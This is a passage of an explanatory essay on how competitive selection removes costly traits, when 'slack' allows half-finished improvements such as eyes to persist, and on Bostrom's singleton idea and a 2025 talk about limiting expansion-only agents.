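But a strategy cycle does not protect a wasteful trait that never helps against any rival. Suppose there are two kinds of paper player in rock-paper-scissors, identical except that one loses *k* in payoff per generation to maintain something with no use in the game. Both meet the same opponents, so their payoffs differ by *k* whichever move is common. The ratio of wasteful players to plain ones therefore falls as e^(−*kt*). If *k* is 1%, the ratio halves every 69 generations, just as it would if the mix of rivals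 never changed. So selection still removes any trait that lowers payoff and is useless in every part of the cycle. Abilities that are useful only now and then can persist if maintaining them between uses reduces payoff only slightly.

Most ways of escaping this process involve the fourth premise failing. When there are few competitors, selection can miss very small disadvantages. In a population of 50, luck matters more than a disadvantage well below 2%. Alexander's 2014 essay lists spare resources, physical limits and coordination among the things that hold the process back, along with contests in which winning requires pleasing people. A restaurant that drops everything its customers enjoy will lose them, but this protects only what people with money want.

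Competitive pressure can also block improvements that would make a competitor stronger. Scott Alexander's *Studies On Slack* (2020) imagines a planet where animals need three separate parts before they can see, and each part raises the food they need by 1%. An animal with a complete eye would beat everything else. But under fierce competition, if the extra food lowered growth by 1% per generation, a lineage with only the first part would fall to about 5% of its starting share relative to its blind rivals within 300 generations. It would probably vanish before the other parts arrived, so eyes can evolve only where competition is weak enough for half-finished designs to last. The disk-drive makers fit this pattern well, since the sheltered firms led in technology, though they also show that shelter can weaken a firm's ability to compete.

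Evolution doesn't automatically provide such slack. Within a group, animals that skip the useless first part do better, just as fast rocks outgrew slow ones within each patch. Slack lasts only if groups that have it outlive groups that don't, or if someone enforces it.

Bostrom concluded that people would have to take control of their own evolution, and that this would require a single authority at the highest level, which he called a singleton. The speaker in the 2025 talk was warier. He said that preventing the rise of agents that live only to expand would take a great deal of foresight and control over what anyone may create, and that such control can easily turn into tyranny or stagnation, but he still thought the best futures would probably need some of it. A listener asked what would happen if a civilization that had limited its own competitors met one from elsewhere that hadn't. He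 conceded that the first would lose or be drawn into an arms race, though he doubted that any other civilization was near enough to meet.
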